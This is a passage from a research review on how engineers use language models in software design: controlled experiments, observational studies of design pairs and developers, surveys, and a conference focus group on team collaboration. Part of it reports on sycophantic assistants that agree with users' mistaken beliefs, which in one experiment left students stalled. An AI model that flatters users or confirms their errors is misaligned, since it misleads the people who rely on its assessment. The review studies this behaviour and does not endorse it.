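The result fits the idea that people already have much of the bias before they consult a model, and that the conversation neither creates nor removes it. The result is preliminary, though, and an effect may exist even if it wasn't statistically significant. The same study found that generative AI was better than groups of people at identifying credible information, so a model can evidently assess evidence well without changing the mind of the person who consults it.

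People can also narrow the evidence before a model has answered. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that users of both Google and ChatGPT limited what they learned by asking narrow questions. Someone worried about coffee might search for the risks of caffeine instead of its effects. Prompting people to correct for this had limited success. Search engines and assistants that the researchers designed to give broader answers changed beliefs more. If an engineer asked only about the benefits of microservices, an assistant built that way might also mention alternatives.

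### From short experiments to engineering teams

These experiments assigned assistants at random, so they can show that an assistant's behaviour caused a change in belief or performance, but only over a short time. The students had 15 minutes with each assistant, and most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants finished all ten decisions in about an hour. The effect of the ordinary assistant did not noticeably grow or fade over that hour.

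Engineers might learn to discount an assistant's agreement over a longer period. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, sycophancy did less damage to the beliefs of students who used AI often, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others did. But these people had chosen to use AI often and may have differed from the rest to begin with, so neither result shows that practice makes people more resistant.

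It is also unclear how far expertise would help. A student in Bo and colleagues' study said that wrong answers are easy to spot in a field one knows well, and an experienced engineer would probably reject the irrelevant code that misled the novices. But the same engineer may hold a mistaken belief about the ordering system more firmly than a student would, and can give a model more persuasive reasons to agree.

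With the sycophantic assistant, the students made almost no progress on average, even though they could run the program and see its score after each change. Engineers get no such score when they design an architecture.

These experiments compared the agreeable assistant with a more critical assistant, with random numbers or with no adviser. None included a colleague who knows the system, which is an engineer's usual alternative. The experiments also ended too early to measure skill. A student who corrected a misconception during the session might have forgotten the correction a month later, and one who struggled with bad advice might have learned from the struggle.

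## Observations of designers working with a language model

In those experiments, the researchers set the task and controlled how the assistant behaved. In observational studies, people have access to an ordinary model and decide whether to consult it, what to ask and what to do with the answer. These studies cannot show what would have happened without the model, but in the study closest to architecture, every designer could also argue with a colleague.

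### Eighteen pairs and a bicycle-parking app

For *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design* (2026), Jackson, Cha and colleagues watched 18 pairs of software professionals design a mobile app that helps university students find bicycle parking. Each pair received pictures of the screens and a list of six features, such as searching for bike parks near a destination and reading reviews of them. They had up to 90 minutes to write a design document, which typically covered the app's structure and database. Almost all the pairs worked over video calls. They could use any drawing and writing tools they liked, as well as a chat tool the researchers had built. The researchers recorded the sessions, logged every prompt and interviewed each pair afterwards.

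The 36 participants averaged 11 years' experience, though in four pairs both partners had less than three years. Most had recruited their own partner, and the researchers matched two pairs.

The sessions ran from September 2023 to February 2024, and the chat tool used GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the model was already old when the study appeared in 2026. Jackson and colleagues recommend repeating the study with a newer model, but they don't expect radically different results. They did not assess the quality of the designs and reached no conclusion on whether the model improved them or only changed how the pairs arrived at them.

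The pairs relied on the model to very different degrees:

| Role of the model | Pairs | How they worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Designed the app themselves |
| Information source | 5 | Asked for specific information, for example about Google Maps, and wrote the design themselves |
| Generator | 8 | Had the model draft at least one part, such as a data model, and usually revised it |
| Producer | 3 | Had the model write the whole design and steered it with prompts |

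Two pairs did not use the model. One thought that explaining the problem to the model might take as much effort as solving it. The other distrusted models and looked things up on Stack Overflow. Design experience did not appear to affect which role a pair chose.

Ten of the 16 pairs that used the model mainly shared one conversation. One partner typed, and the other, who could often see the screen, helped word the prompts and judge the answers. The other six pairs kept separate conversations while they designed together. Five of these six also split up for part of the session, and each partner worked alone on a different part of the design, with their own conversation or without the model.

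Partners who used separate conversations with the model sometimes ended up with different designs. In one pair that wanted the model to produce everything, both partners began with similar prompts, but their designs became so different that they let one partner do all the prompting. An engineering team could use these differences to generate options, provided its members compared the results before choosing one.

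### Careful checking, few alternatives

Most participants checked the model's answers carefully against the requirements or their own drafts, and the novices were no less careful than the others. One pair kept only three of the ten quality requirements that the model suggested. Another redrew a generated diagram by hand and found mistakes in it. This behavior was far from cognitive surrender and differed from that of the debugging students, who simply followed a sycophantic assistant. But the 2023 model's mistakes may have kept people alert, and designers might check a newer model less closely if they rarely found mistakes in its answers.

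Jackson and colleagues conclude that starting from a generated draft anchored designs early and curtailed the search for alternatives. Only three pairs of designers asked for a different answer. In one pair, both partners entered similar prompts in separate conversations. Another pair entered the same prompt again, and the third cleared the conversation and started over. All three pairs went back to the same model, whose repeated answers probably shared many assumptions.

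Two pairs' decisions show how much the outcome depended on what the designers asked and how the model replied. One pair asked the model to recommend a structure for the app's server side. The model described the trade-offs between a monolith and a "serverless" design, in which a cloud company runs pieces of the program on demand, but left the choice to the pair. They chose serverless. The other pair asked for the most widely supported framework that was easy to learn and worked on any phone. The model recommended React Native, and the pair adopted it. They also asked which database tables the app needed, decided that the model had named "the three main things", and kept them without considering others.

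The task may have encouraged participants to settle on a design early. Jackson, Prikladnicki and colleagues (2026) mention in *Exploring Creativity in Human-Human-LLM Collaborative Software Design*, a companion paper on the same sessions, that participants expected the researchers to judge their designs on completeness. With 90 minutes to cover six features, it was sensible to accept an adequate draft. Exploration was limited, but five pairs did ask the model about possible solutions, often before they drafted anything.

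### What the model added and what the partner added

Using the model made participants more confident in their designs. One called it "good as a verification" and described designing something, then getting ChatGPT to verify it. Nobody measured whether the added confidence was justified. If the model approved most plans, its approval should have had little effect on participants' confidence.

Another pair prepared a data model, asked the language model to generate one too, and compared the two. This is a better check as long as the prompt leaves out the pair's own version, because the output then can't be biased toward it. One of the pair said that the language model "caught some stuff I missed".

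Another participant thought that their human partner had protected the design from the participant's own errors. Working alone, this person said, "ChatGPT would have gone astray based on the wrong assumptions I might have", or because of the wrong questions. This is the first of the three routes to confirmation, in which the engineer's framing shapes the answer. The remark is a guess about working alone, but the recordings give it some support. Jackson and colleagues searched the transcripts for moments when a designer saw the problem in a new way or noticed a complication. They never saw the model reshape the problem or raise a complication itself, though what it wrote sometimes led the designers to do so. For example, the model proposed a database table that stored every search as a location. One partner then wondered whether the app should remember the place the user finally chose or the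 words they had typed, and the pair opened Google Maps to see how it handled this.

The model did add new ideas to some designs. The companion paper counts 29 elements across the 18 documents that were new, surprising and valuable compared with the written requirements. Of these, 15 came from the designers, nine from the model, and five from both together, for example when the model elaborated on a designer's idea. The model's suggestions included information about how accessible each bike park was and a check for inappropriate content in reviews.

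All nine of those suggestions appeared in the designs of four pairs, and three of the nine were the same idea, tracking how full each bike park was. The model can therefore broaden each design and still make the designs more alike. One of the pairs that worked without the model also thought of tracking occupancy.

Both designs made without the model contained at least one creative element, compared with 11 of the 16 made with it. This difference is almost no evidence of the model's effect, because even if the model had none, two pairs picked at random from the 18 would both have had such an element about half the time. The five pairs whose designs had no creative element are more suggestive. Four of them had pasted much of the requirements document into the prompt and asked the model to generate some or all of the design. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this fixed the definition of the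 problem in advance, so the model returned a solution that closely matched the document.

### What developers ask about design

*Using LLMs in Software Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined questions from developers' own projects, whereas the laboratory study gave everyone the same new app to design. The researchers collected 3,217 ChatGPT conversations that developers had linked to between May 2023 and January 2025 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. The conversations involved many successive versions of ChatGPT. Of the 3,217 conversations, 291 concerned design, and these contained 376 separate tasks. In June 2025 the researchers also surveyed 65 practitioners about their use of models for design.

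| Purpose | Shared conversations (376 tasks) | Survey (65 people, several answers allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| To learn about a design concept | 121 (32%) | 43 (66%) |
| To get code that follows a design | 114 (30%) | 27 (42%) |
| To get a recommended design | 89 (24%) | 31 (48%) |
| To check an existing design | 52 (14%) | 19 (29%) |

Developers do bring existing plans to a model, though this was the least common purpose in both sources. Wang and colleagues define these requests as presenting a design and expecting ChatGPT to identify flaws and inconsistencies. In their example, a developer describes a system for staging files and asks the model to "show me the unreasonable aspects", which invites criticism far more than "is this sound?" does. But the figure of 52 does not separate developers who wanted criticism from any who wanted approval. It also reflects only the opening prompt of each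 task, so a developer who asked for a recommendation and then spent ten messages defending a favourite option would count as seeking a recommendation.

Fewer than three of the bicycle-parking pairs asked the model to check an existing design, though one participant praised it for verification.

Most of the GitHub tasks were smaller in scope than the decision to split up an ordering system. About 54% concerned the detailed design of classes, 30% were at the architectural level, and the rest concerned short code idioms. Wang and colleagues also sorted the tasks by subject. The 52 tasks that were mainly about a system's overall structure took a median of 11 rounds of question and answer, and none ended after a single round. The median was five rounds for all tasks and two for questions about design patterns, which are named, well-documented solutions to common problems.

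Long conversations give the developer time to supply the facts about the system that architects have complained models lack. They also give a mistaken premise more time to take hold, as Du suggested, and the developer more chances to push for a preferred answer. The number of rounds doesn't show which of these happened. Half of these architecture tasks opened with a question about design knowledge, so many of the developers may not have had a plan to defend at first.

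Developers had posted 133 of the 291 conversations in GitHub issues, discussions or pull requests (proposed changes to the code), so the model's advice became part of a discussion that others could read and comment on. But someone who consulted a model to avoid asking a colleague would have little reason to post the exchange, so this collection probably misses much of the behaviour that worries critics.

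### Practitioners who credit models with finding flaws

When Wang and colleagues asked an open question about benefits, 25 of the 65 practitioners described models as a better way to search for design information, and 22 mentioned early detection of design flaws. One found models "capable of noticing errors that I haven't noticed". Another said models gave constructive feedback on uploaded designs until no evident inconsistencies remained. Nine said models helped them choose technologies, including one whose company had been using very old ones.

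These answers count against the concern that models merely confirm what engineers believe, because a third of practitioners volunteered that a model finds faults in their designs. The true share with this experience may be higher, since people answering an open question rarely list every benefit they have noticed.

The survey did not check whether the flaws were real. Models that review code often report errors in correct programs, and a developer who fixed an imaginary flaw might remember the fix as a success. Still, finding one real flaw may justify several false alarms. Stopping once the model finds no more faults is riskier, because the model may have missed an important one.

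The most common complaints were that answers were too long (32 people) and that code generated from a design would not run (28). None of the six categories of complaint concerned excessive agreement, which is only mildly reassuring because half the students in the debugging experiment noticed no difference between a sycophantic assistant and one that corrected them. The eight people who complained that models depend too heavily on the context they receive all had more than five years' experience. Experienced engineers may be better at noticing when an answer ignores something important about the system.

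The survey's sample was also small and self-selected, with 65 valid responses to 1,130 invitations. Wang and colleagues rejected responses they considered inconsistent, such as those naming the same thing as both a benefit and a drawback. That rule could exclude someone who gave what is probably the most accurate answer, that models catch some design flaws and overlook others.

### Fourteen developers, action by action

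The most detailed observations concern programming rather than architecture. For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Zhou, Saghi and colleagues watched seven students and seven professionals each work for an hour on their own projects or open-source ones. The developers thought aloud and used whichever assistants they liked, most often ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The researchers do not name the model versions, but they consulted one of their sources in February 2024, so the models probably date from around then.

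The researchers divided each recording into actions, meaning distinct steps towards a single goal, such as reading an answer, editing code or writing a prompt. They worked with a cognitive psychologist to remove duplicates and irrelevant entries from a list of 239 known biases, then grouped the remaining 90 into 15 categories. Two of the researchers examined what each developer did and said, labelled any biases they saw, and discussed the labels until they agreed. They also marked actions that the developer later undid, redid or discarded.

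Of 2,013 actions, 983 (48.8%) showed at least one bias. The rate was 56.4% for the 808 actions that involved a model and about 44% for the others. The article's abstract wrongly gives 56.4% as the share of biased actions that involved a model; that share was about 46%.

These were the most common biases in the actions that involved a model. One action could show several.

| Bias | Meaning | Actions | Share later reversed |
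|---|---|---|---|
| Instant gratification | Taking a quick result despite later costs | 156 | 29% |
| Suggester preference | Trusting an automated suggestion without evidence that it is better | 102 | 22% |
| Familiarity preference | Preferring known tools and approaches | 89 | 28% |
| Memory bias | Relying on what one remembers most recently or easily | 80 | 33% |
| Belief confirmation | Choosing or interpreting information to fit existing beliefs | 77 | 34% |
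| Fixation | Sticking to an initial assumption | 76 | 43% |

Belief confirmation, the bias closest to the concern about models, ranked only fifth. In one case, a developer accepted ChatGPT's suggestion of a charting library because the developer already had that library in mind. The library is popular, so the model may well have suggested it without any hint from the developer. In another case, the bias led a developer to dismiss a correct answer from ChatGPT as wrong, because an earlier faulty answer had made the developer suspicious.

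The two leading biases look more like cognitive surrender than confirmation. One developer copied some page styling from ChatGPT despite doubting that it would work. It overwrote the existing styling and broke the page, and the developer had to ask ChatGPT to restore it. Another, who wanted a web dashboard without writing any HTML, pasted in a complete program without reading it. When it failed, the developer did the same with a second assistant until a version ran seven minutes later.

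The difference between 56% and 44% does not show that models cause bias. People may use a model for the tasks they find hardest or dullest, where they would have been careless anyway. Some of the categories also apply more readily to working with a model than to other work. Thanking an assistant, for example, could count as "humanization", an error that is hard to make while editing a file alone. The statistical tests treat the 2,013 actions as independent, although only 14 people produced them, so the difference is less certain than the tests imply.

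A comparison with earlier research is more favourable to models. In 2020, Chattopadhyay and colleagues used ten categories of bias to study developers working without language models, and labelled 45.7% of their actions biased. Zhou and colleagues applied the same categories to their own recordings and found a similar rate, 47.1%. Their developers also reversed fewer actions, 25% compared with 53% in the earlier study. Models may have helped them avoid dead ends, or the developers may have left more mistakes in place because they had not yet noticed them. The two studies involved different people, projects and researchers, so neither comparison is firm.

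Among actions that involved a model, developers reversed those labeled as biased about as often as the rest (29.8% versus about 29%). Fixation and familiarity preference were the only categories of bias significantly associated with reversals. Many of the other decisions labeled as biased may have been reasonable shortcuts, or their problems may have appeared after the observed hour.

### Why the studies disagree about scrutiny

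Most of Jackson and colleagues' designers checked the model's answers carefully, whereas Zhou and colleagues often saw developers accept answers without reading them. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because a programmer can run pasted code in seconds without reading it, but a designer has to read the proposal. The setting may also matter. In a pair, someone who wants to accept an answer usually has to say so aloud to a partner who has read it too. Zhou and colleagues' developers also thought aloud, but they had no partner who could disagree.

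The studies also measured different things. Jackson and colleagues described how pairs handled answers in general, and a pair could scrutinise a data model thoroughly without ever questioning whether the app needed one like it. Zhou and colleagues judged individual steps, so a developer who was careful for most of an hour could still produce dozens of biased actions. The practitioners who credited models with finding flaws were recalling their experience as a whole, which probably favours memorable successes.

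None of the three studies measured sycophancy, because the designers each asked their own questions once, in their own words. A designer may have received an agreeable answer because the plan was good.

### What observers saw that participants did not report

Early anchoring is the clearest example of a problem that appeared in the recordings but that participants did not mention. In interviews, the designers talked about trust, confidence and the value of a partner. One was glad that the pair "didn't have to start from scratch", while the researchers, watching the same kind of behaviour, saw a draft narrow the range of options the designers considered. Both descriptions can be accurate, because designers cannot easily report options that never came to mind.

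Observers also noticed wasted effort that participants might have forgotten. One pair had agreed that the app needed user accounts, but restarted the whole discussion when an answer from the model mentioned accounts. In the GitHub study, the largest group of tasks took more than ten rounds of conversation, while the largest group of survey respondents said that a design issue typically took four to ten. The two sources cover different people and tools, so faulty memory is only one possible explanation for the difference.

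Zhou and colleagues used short fictional scenarios to ask 22 other developers how often each kind of bias occurs. More than half said that developers often or always accept default options, and more than half said the same about seeing meaning in coincidences, but the researchers had observed neither in 14 hours of recordings. Trust in automated suggestions was the second most common bias in the recordings that involved a model, but it was not among the eight that most respondents considered frequent. People may find it hard to recognise deference to a machine, including their own. However, the survey asked about developers in general, and a scenario can make a rare mistake sound familiar.

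Asking designers about their work reveals things that watching them cannot, such as why two pairs avoided the model. It also covers events outside a single session, such as a model helping a company replace its old technology, which 90 minutes of video could not have shown. The 22 developers also suggested remedies. Peer support, such as code review and pair programming, was the only practice they linked to all 15 categories of bias. This is their judgement about what would help, which Zhou and colleagues did not test.

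### What a comparison group would add

*Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (Zhang, Wen and Tempero, 2026) compares three groups of Java projects that implement Kalah, a board game about moving seeds between pits. The first group came from students who took a postgraduate course before language models were widely used, and the second came from a later class given the same assignment. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the third group entirely by themselves.

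The models' projects were smaller, less complex and had fewer code smells for their size, but they were also more likely to leave out concepts that the requirements implied should be separate parts of the program, such as a player or a store for captured seeds. On many measures, the later students' projects were closer to the models' than the earlier students' were, and the later students also tended to oversimplify. Without the earlier class for comparison, this might have looked like a preference for simple designs. The comparison makes it plausible that models influenced the later students but doesn't prove it, because the two classes may have differed in other ways and the later students may have used models to very different degrees.

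The bicycle-parking study needs a similar comparison to show whether the model caused the anchoring. Designers also anchor without a model, and anchoring was the most common bias in the interviews about technical debt. If most pairs without a model also kept their first workable idea, the model would have changed where that idea came from but not how long people looked for a better one. The two pairs that declined to use the model cannot settle this, because they are too few and they chose to work without it out of confidence or distrust.

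A stronger study would assign designers at random to work in pairs without a model, in pairs with one, or alone with one. Comparing the two kinds of pair would show how the model changes a conversation between colleagues. Comparing designers working alone with a model to pairs without one would directly test the critics' worry that the model replaces the colleague. Researchers could count the structures each group considered and the complications it raised, and have experienced architects rate the designs without knowing who had used a model.

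Such a study would have to be larger than the existing one. Suppose 80% of pairs without a model considered a second structure, but only 50% of pairs with a model did. To have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 39 pairs in each group.

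## What engineers report about consulting colleagues less

A laboratory study can assign designers to work with either a colleague or a model, but engineers at work choose for themselves. Most of what researchers know about that choice comes from asking engineers how their work has changed. In their answers, engineers often don't distinguish between questions, design arguments and disagreement.

Engineers widely report asking a model questions they once asked colleagues. The evidence on whether teams also argue about designs less is mixed, and no published study appears to have measured whether they disagree less when they meet. If the engineer who wants to split the ordering system asks an assistant how to lock a database row, instead of asking the colleague who maintains the database, the design is probably none the worse. It matters more if the team stops meeting to discuss the split.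 The team might also keep its meetings but hear less disagreement in them, for example because everyone prepared with the same assistant.

### Where routine questions go

For *Transforming Software Development with Generative AI*, Ulfsnes, Moe and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 people who build software, including developers, designers and managers. They found that engineers were asking AI for help instead of their co-workers, and concluded that this affected how teams learn.

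Marie Salomon of the University of British Columbia and five colleagues later studied the change in more detail in *From Disruptions to Discussions* (2026), published in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*. The newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership summarises the results in *How does GenAI change when and how teammates talk to each other?* The researchers followed 30 professional developers for 5 to 12 working days, collected 834 short reports from them and interviewed 22 of them. They then surveyed another 131 developers. Of those surveyed, 51% said they now asked AI for technical help they would once have sought from a person, and 62% found it easier to ask AI because they did not fear embarrassment. Developers may therefore be asking AI some questions that they would never have asked a colleague.

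Evidence is mixed on whether developers are interrupted less by colleagues, as would be expected if half of developers have redirected their questions. The developers whom the researchers followed reported fewer interruptions, but in the larger survey 28% agreed that interruptions had dropped, 32% disagreed and 40% were neutral. Developers whose teams had fully built AI into their work were more likely to report a drop (p = 0.03). That result needs replication because it may come from the regressions labeled exploratory in the study's data package, *Dataset For: From Disruptions to Discussions* (2025). Another survey of developers, *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), found team communication largely unchanged and little or no reduction in meetings and email. Among its frequent AI users, 76.3% did not report fewer interruptions.

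*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar mixture. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them in August 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were its most capable models. Questions that employees used to ask colleagues now went to Claude first. One employee said that Claude had reduced their dependence on their team by 80%, but that the remaining 20% was crucial. About half of the employees still reported that collaboration in their team had not changed.

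Another employee sent 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude, but also asked far more questions than before. For example, if someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks 50 in total, with 80% going to Claude, they still ask colleagues ten.

Which colleagues ask questions may matter more than how many do. A senior engineer at Anthropic regretted that junior staff came with questions less often, but accepted that they got better answers and learned faster. The junior engineer may gain even though the senior one no longer hears what the junior is working on. Other employees were glad not to take up a colleague's time, and one disliked hearing "have you asked Claude?" as the standard reply to a question.

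Anthropic's employees are unusually heavy users of Claude, which their employer sells, and their answers were not anonymous. The company interviewed the first 53 people who responded, so people with strong views about Claude were probably overrepresented. Anthropic says the findings probably don't generalise to other organisations.

### Has anyone measured isolation?

Self-reports cannot establish whether teams have become more isolated. *The 2026 engineer paradox*, published on 9 July 2026 by LeadDev, an outlet for engineering managers, acknowledges that no study had yet measured whether AI directly makes engineers lonelier or teams more siloed, with knowledge staying within separate people or groups.

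The article infers the danger from other findings. AI tools let individuals do more alone, and a study of more than 61,000 Microsoft employees found that remote work had made collaboration more static and siloed. The article adds that people learn much of what binds a team, such as the odd history of its system, only by working together. The comparison with remote work is uncertain. LeadDev expects AI to do more damage because it replaces colleagues, whereas remote colleagues can still answer a message. But engineers who use AI may still sit and have lunch together, unlike remote colleagues.

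LeadDev's *AI-coding agents kill team collaboration* (2026) reported on a study that might seem to supply the missing measurement. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 25,264 pull requests that the AI agents GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code created in 2,361 popular projects between May and July 2025. In 78.9% of the pull requests, one person both reviewed the agent's work and changed it, though the published counts come to about 77%. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the work and nobody changed it. Only 11.3% involved more than one person.

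These figures describe how people supervise agents, but they do not show that collaboration has declined. Showing a decline would require comparing them with changes that people wrote themselves, in the same projects or in earlier years, and Raida has no such comparison. Projects with one to five contributors also averaged 50.2 agent pull requests each, compared with 5.6 in medium-sized projects and 6.7 in large ones. Some of these small projects may have had nobody else to review the work. Larger projects involved several people more often, although one person still handled most of their agent pull requests.

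The pattern could still reduce shared knowledge of the code. When an agent writes a change and one developer reviews it, only one person has seen the code, instead of the two who would have seen it if another developer had written it. But the developers may have discussed the design at a whiteboard or in a private chat, neither of which would appear in the GitHub data.

An experiment that did measure connections between colleagues found the opposite of what LeadDev feared. HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026), a February podcast episode, describes a randomised field experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams. The AI system was "grounded", meaning that it drew on the company's own knowledge. It made employees more central in collaboration and knowledge-sharing networks, which roughly means better connected to the people around them, and specialists became more sought after.

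This is better evidence of cause and effect than interviews or pull requests, but it may not apply to an engineer who consults a general assistant alone. A system that contains a company's documents can reveal who knows about a subject. In *The “Bug-Free” Workforce*, Hudetz and Olive describe building internal tools for this purpose, which name the people who did the original work and direct users to them. Centrality also measures connections, so a specialist could become more central by answering more questions without debating any design.

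### Design discussions

The 131 developers in *From Disruptions to Discussions* took different needs to AI and to their colleagues, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership.

| Need | Where developers turned | Share of developers |
|---|---|---|
| How to implement an algorithm | AI | 71% |
| Breaking down a task | AI | 60% |
| Brainstorming options | AI | 59% |
| Clarifying business logic or requirements | Colleagues | 65% |
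| How the team had done something before | Colleagues | 50% |

The conversations that remained between colleagues shifted towards clarification, reasoning together and weighing alternatives. A team can still have fewer design discussions than before, even if they make up a larger share of its conversations. For example, a team that used to have 40 conversations a week, ten of them about design alternatives, might now have 16, eight of them about alternatives. The share has doubled from a quarter to a half, but the team has two fewer design discussions each week.

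Developers who brainstorm design options with a model first may bring colleagues a better set of alternatives, or only the one they chose. The survey figures do not distinguish between the two.

A study of students shows in more detail how people can stop discussing design with each other. In *An Exploration of How Generative AI Affects Workflow and Collaboration*, Salomon, Chin and colleagues (2025) studied a third-year software engineering course at the University of British Columbia. The students worked in pairs for 12 weeks on a system for querying data about courses and teaching rooms. Its requirements changed in each of three phases, so a poor early design could make later work harder. The students could use any AI tools, and most often named ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot.

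Of the 364 students in the class, 349 answered the survey, and 84% of students reported using AI on the project. The researchers then interviewed 24 users. Many turned to AI before their partner, especially when the partner was unavailable. In those cases, AI may have replaced waiting more than conversation. Students also pasted in code for what one called an "instant code review", which they might otherwise have asked a partner or teaching assistant to do.

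The students' design work seems to have suffered more than their partnerships did. Students said they started programming sooner and spent less time on requirements and design, and one said that ChatGPT let them "kind of skip the planning phase a bit more". Some asked it for a blueprint of the system and later asked it to check whether their code matched the requirements. Partners who work this way may never discuss two possible structures, even if they get on well and talk every day.

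Some discussions also began when one student offered ChatGPT's answer to the other's problem, and the two then decided whether it suited their code. Salomon and colleagues consider AI a net benefit to teamwork in the course, because students spent less time stuck and spent their time together on the questions where they most needed help. They leave open how students will learn to negotiate ideas and resolve disagreements if they interact less.

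The study has no measurements from earlier years, so the evidence for the reported decline in talking and planning comes from the interviews and the researchers' knowledge of how the course used to run. The interviews also did not include the 16% of students who avoided AI, 60% of whom worried about becoming too reliant on it. Findings from pairs are also weak evidence about a team of five, where a third person can insist on a discussion that two others would skip.

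Professionals may be more deliberate about keeping design work from AI. Anthropic's employees consistently said that they handled strategic thinking themselves, along with design decisions that needed organisational context or "taste". But the share of their Claude Code transcripts that involved code design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9% between February and August 2025. These percentages are shares of AI use, so they do not show how much planning people still did together.

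One engineer there described a change that could increase discussion. Building something, scheduling meetings and revising the result used to take a couple of weeks. With Claude, it could become a working session of a couple of hours, in which colleagues give feedback as the software changes. A team could use such a session to compare a split ordering system with the existing one, debating working prototypes instead of diagrams.

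### How a small question becomes an argument

If engineers ask their colleagues fewer routine questions, they may also argue less about design, even if nobody intends it. Hudetz and Olive, who write from experience in product design, point out that a two-minute exchange can grow into twenty minutes at a whiteboard, and that a quick question can expose a fundamental misunderstanding.

A junior engineer working on the ordering system might ask the database's maintainer how to lock a stock record from outside the main program. The maintainer would ask why, learn that the stock code was about to become a separate service, and perhaps object that the nightly stock count reads the same table. If the engineer asked an assistant instead, it could answer the locking question correctly, but the maintainer wouldn't hear of the plan until the stock count failed.

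Nobody has counted how often this happens. Most quick questions probably get a quick answer, and each one takes time from the colleague who is interrupted. Hudetz and Olive also cite a survey of 1,488 workers in which those who used AI to remove tedious work reported more social connection with their peers, because they spent less time at the keyboard. If engineers spend the time they save discussing designs, those discussions could improve even as engineers ask each other fewer questions.

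### The focus group at EuroPLoP

The most direct discussion of architects' own work took place in July 2026 at EuroPLoP, a European conference on software design patterns. For *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls led 22 practitioners and researchers through one 90-minute session. Eighteen returned a questionnaire, of whom twelve held academic posts and six worked in industry. Their median experience was 14 years in software development and five in architecture. They used ChatGPT and Claude more than any other tools.

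One participant said the link between junior and senior engineers was disappearing: "instead of going to talk to the other person, you ask the AI". Senior engineers had passed on their experience in those conversations. The senior engineer at Anthropic noticed the same change but was more confident that junior engineers gain from it.

Another participant, an architect, worried about accepting a model's first workable design. Without investigating the subject personally, the architect would be "blind to X percent of the solution space". The architect would still have submitted a proper solution and could take responsibility for it, but would be "just not brilliant anymore". Unlike the designers in the bicycle-parking study, this architect had noticed the risk of anchoring. A colleague with different experience might name some of the designs the architect would miss.

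A third exchange closely matches the concern about confirmation. A practitioner enthusiastically described how Claude had confirmed that a component should become a separate service and then made the change, "after a few back and forth". The decision may have been right, but when an agent can also do the work, an engineer can go from an idea to a finished change in one conversation, before any colleague has a reason to look at it.

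The group also discussed cognitive debt. Interpreting the discussion afterwards, the researchers suggest three ways in which it accumulates:

1. People accept a model's decision without understanding the reasons, because it looks plausible and a mistake seems unlikely to do much damage.
2. People do consider the decision, but too briefly to remember it.
3. An agent asks for approval so often that people agree without thinking, as they do with cookie banners on websites. The researchers call this "fly-by approval".

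The three mechanisms could operate even where engineers still have colleagues to consult. Colleagues may slow the loss of skill, though, because an engineer who has to explain a decision must first reconstruct the reasons for it. Fewer questions could therefore weaken the understanding of both the engineers who used to ask them and those who used to answer. The researchers did not test this or any of the mechanisms they proposed.

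Some participants accepted not fully understanding their systems. One thought engineers could still take responsibility for a component without knowing how it worked inside, provided that it was well contained and its behaviour could be measured from outside. This is sensible for a component that converts currencies, but it would be riskier for the ordering system's payment service, whose failures affect the stock and delivery code.

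### Skill, efficiency and who decides

Participants did not agree on whether to keep practising work that a model can do. Some avoided AI for certain tasks because they enjoyed those tasks and feared losing the skill. Others saw no point in practising: "Why would I do something that the thing can do itself?" One participant compared architects to pilots, whom aviation authorities require to fly for a certain time without the autopilot.

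Attendees at a conference on design partly agreed that programming skill is more at risk than architectural thinking. They argued that architecture has always consisted of decisions and trade-offs, while much of programming is translating a specification into code. That argument depends on architects still working through the decisions themselves. An architect who chooses between two options from a model still decides, but no longer practises finding the options. People who attend a design conference may also be inclined to see design as the more durable skill, and only studies that measure ability can show whether they are right.

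The group agreed much more strongly that people should make architectural decisions, answer for them and write the rules that constrain AI agents. But an engineer could satisfy everything the group agreed on without talking to a colleague, by discussing the split only with Claude, checking the result and taking full responsibility for it.

One participant argued that a single architect with AI can now do what used to take a team, without the communication that slows large projects. Someone replied, "tell that to the enterprise". If the first participant is right, the most important change may be that some architects have no peers on the project to consult.

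Design arguments might instead shift to the rules that AI agents must follow. The group spent much of the session on "harness engineering", which means building whatever supplies a model with information about the company and checks its output. One participant described a document of architectural rules that only people may edit and that both developers and agents must follow. If a team debated whether services may share a database and recorded the answer in such a document, that argument would affect many later decisions. If one person wrote the rules alone, the agents would apply that person's preferences across the system, possibly without anyone noticing that there had been a choice.

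These findings come from one session with people who chose to attend it. Nineteen of the 22 participants contributed, some much more than others, and one vocal participant introduced much of the material on harness engineering. The transcript did not identify speakers, so it is unclear how many people shared the worry about junior engineers or the solution space. Three earlier interviews had shaped the researchers' questions. The session is good evidence that experienced people take these problems seriously, but not of how common the problems are.

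### Whether anyone still disagrees

The reports contain only indirect evidence about disagreement. Developers in *From Disruptions to Discussions* said they still went to colleagues because colleagues offer several perspectives, while AI tends to return one consolidated answer. In *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), a developer at a small Italian company also preferred Stack Overflow to AI because it shows several viewpoints before one has to choose. Another developer in the study feared losing "that human confrontation and knowledge exchange". "Confrontation" may come from the Italian *confronto*, which can mean comparing views as well as opposing them. Either meaning fits the worry, but the developer was describing a possible loss, not one the researchers had observed.

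How people think of the model may also affect whether they expect it to object. EuroPLoP participants usually compared it to a junior colleague or a subcontractor, and more than half of the students Salomon and colleagues interviewed saw AI as a team member on par with a junior developer. This view encourages people to check the model's work, but it may not lead them to ask whether their own plan is wrong, since few engineers hire a subcontractor for that. One EuroPLoP participant passed requirements between several models to "watch them insult each other", which produces objections, though the models may share blind spots.

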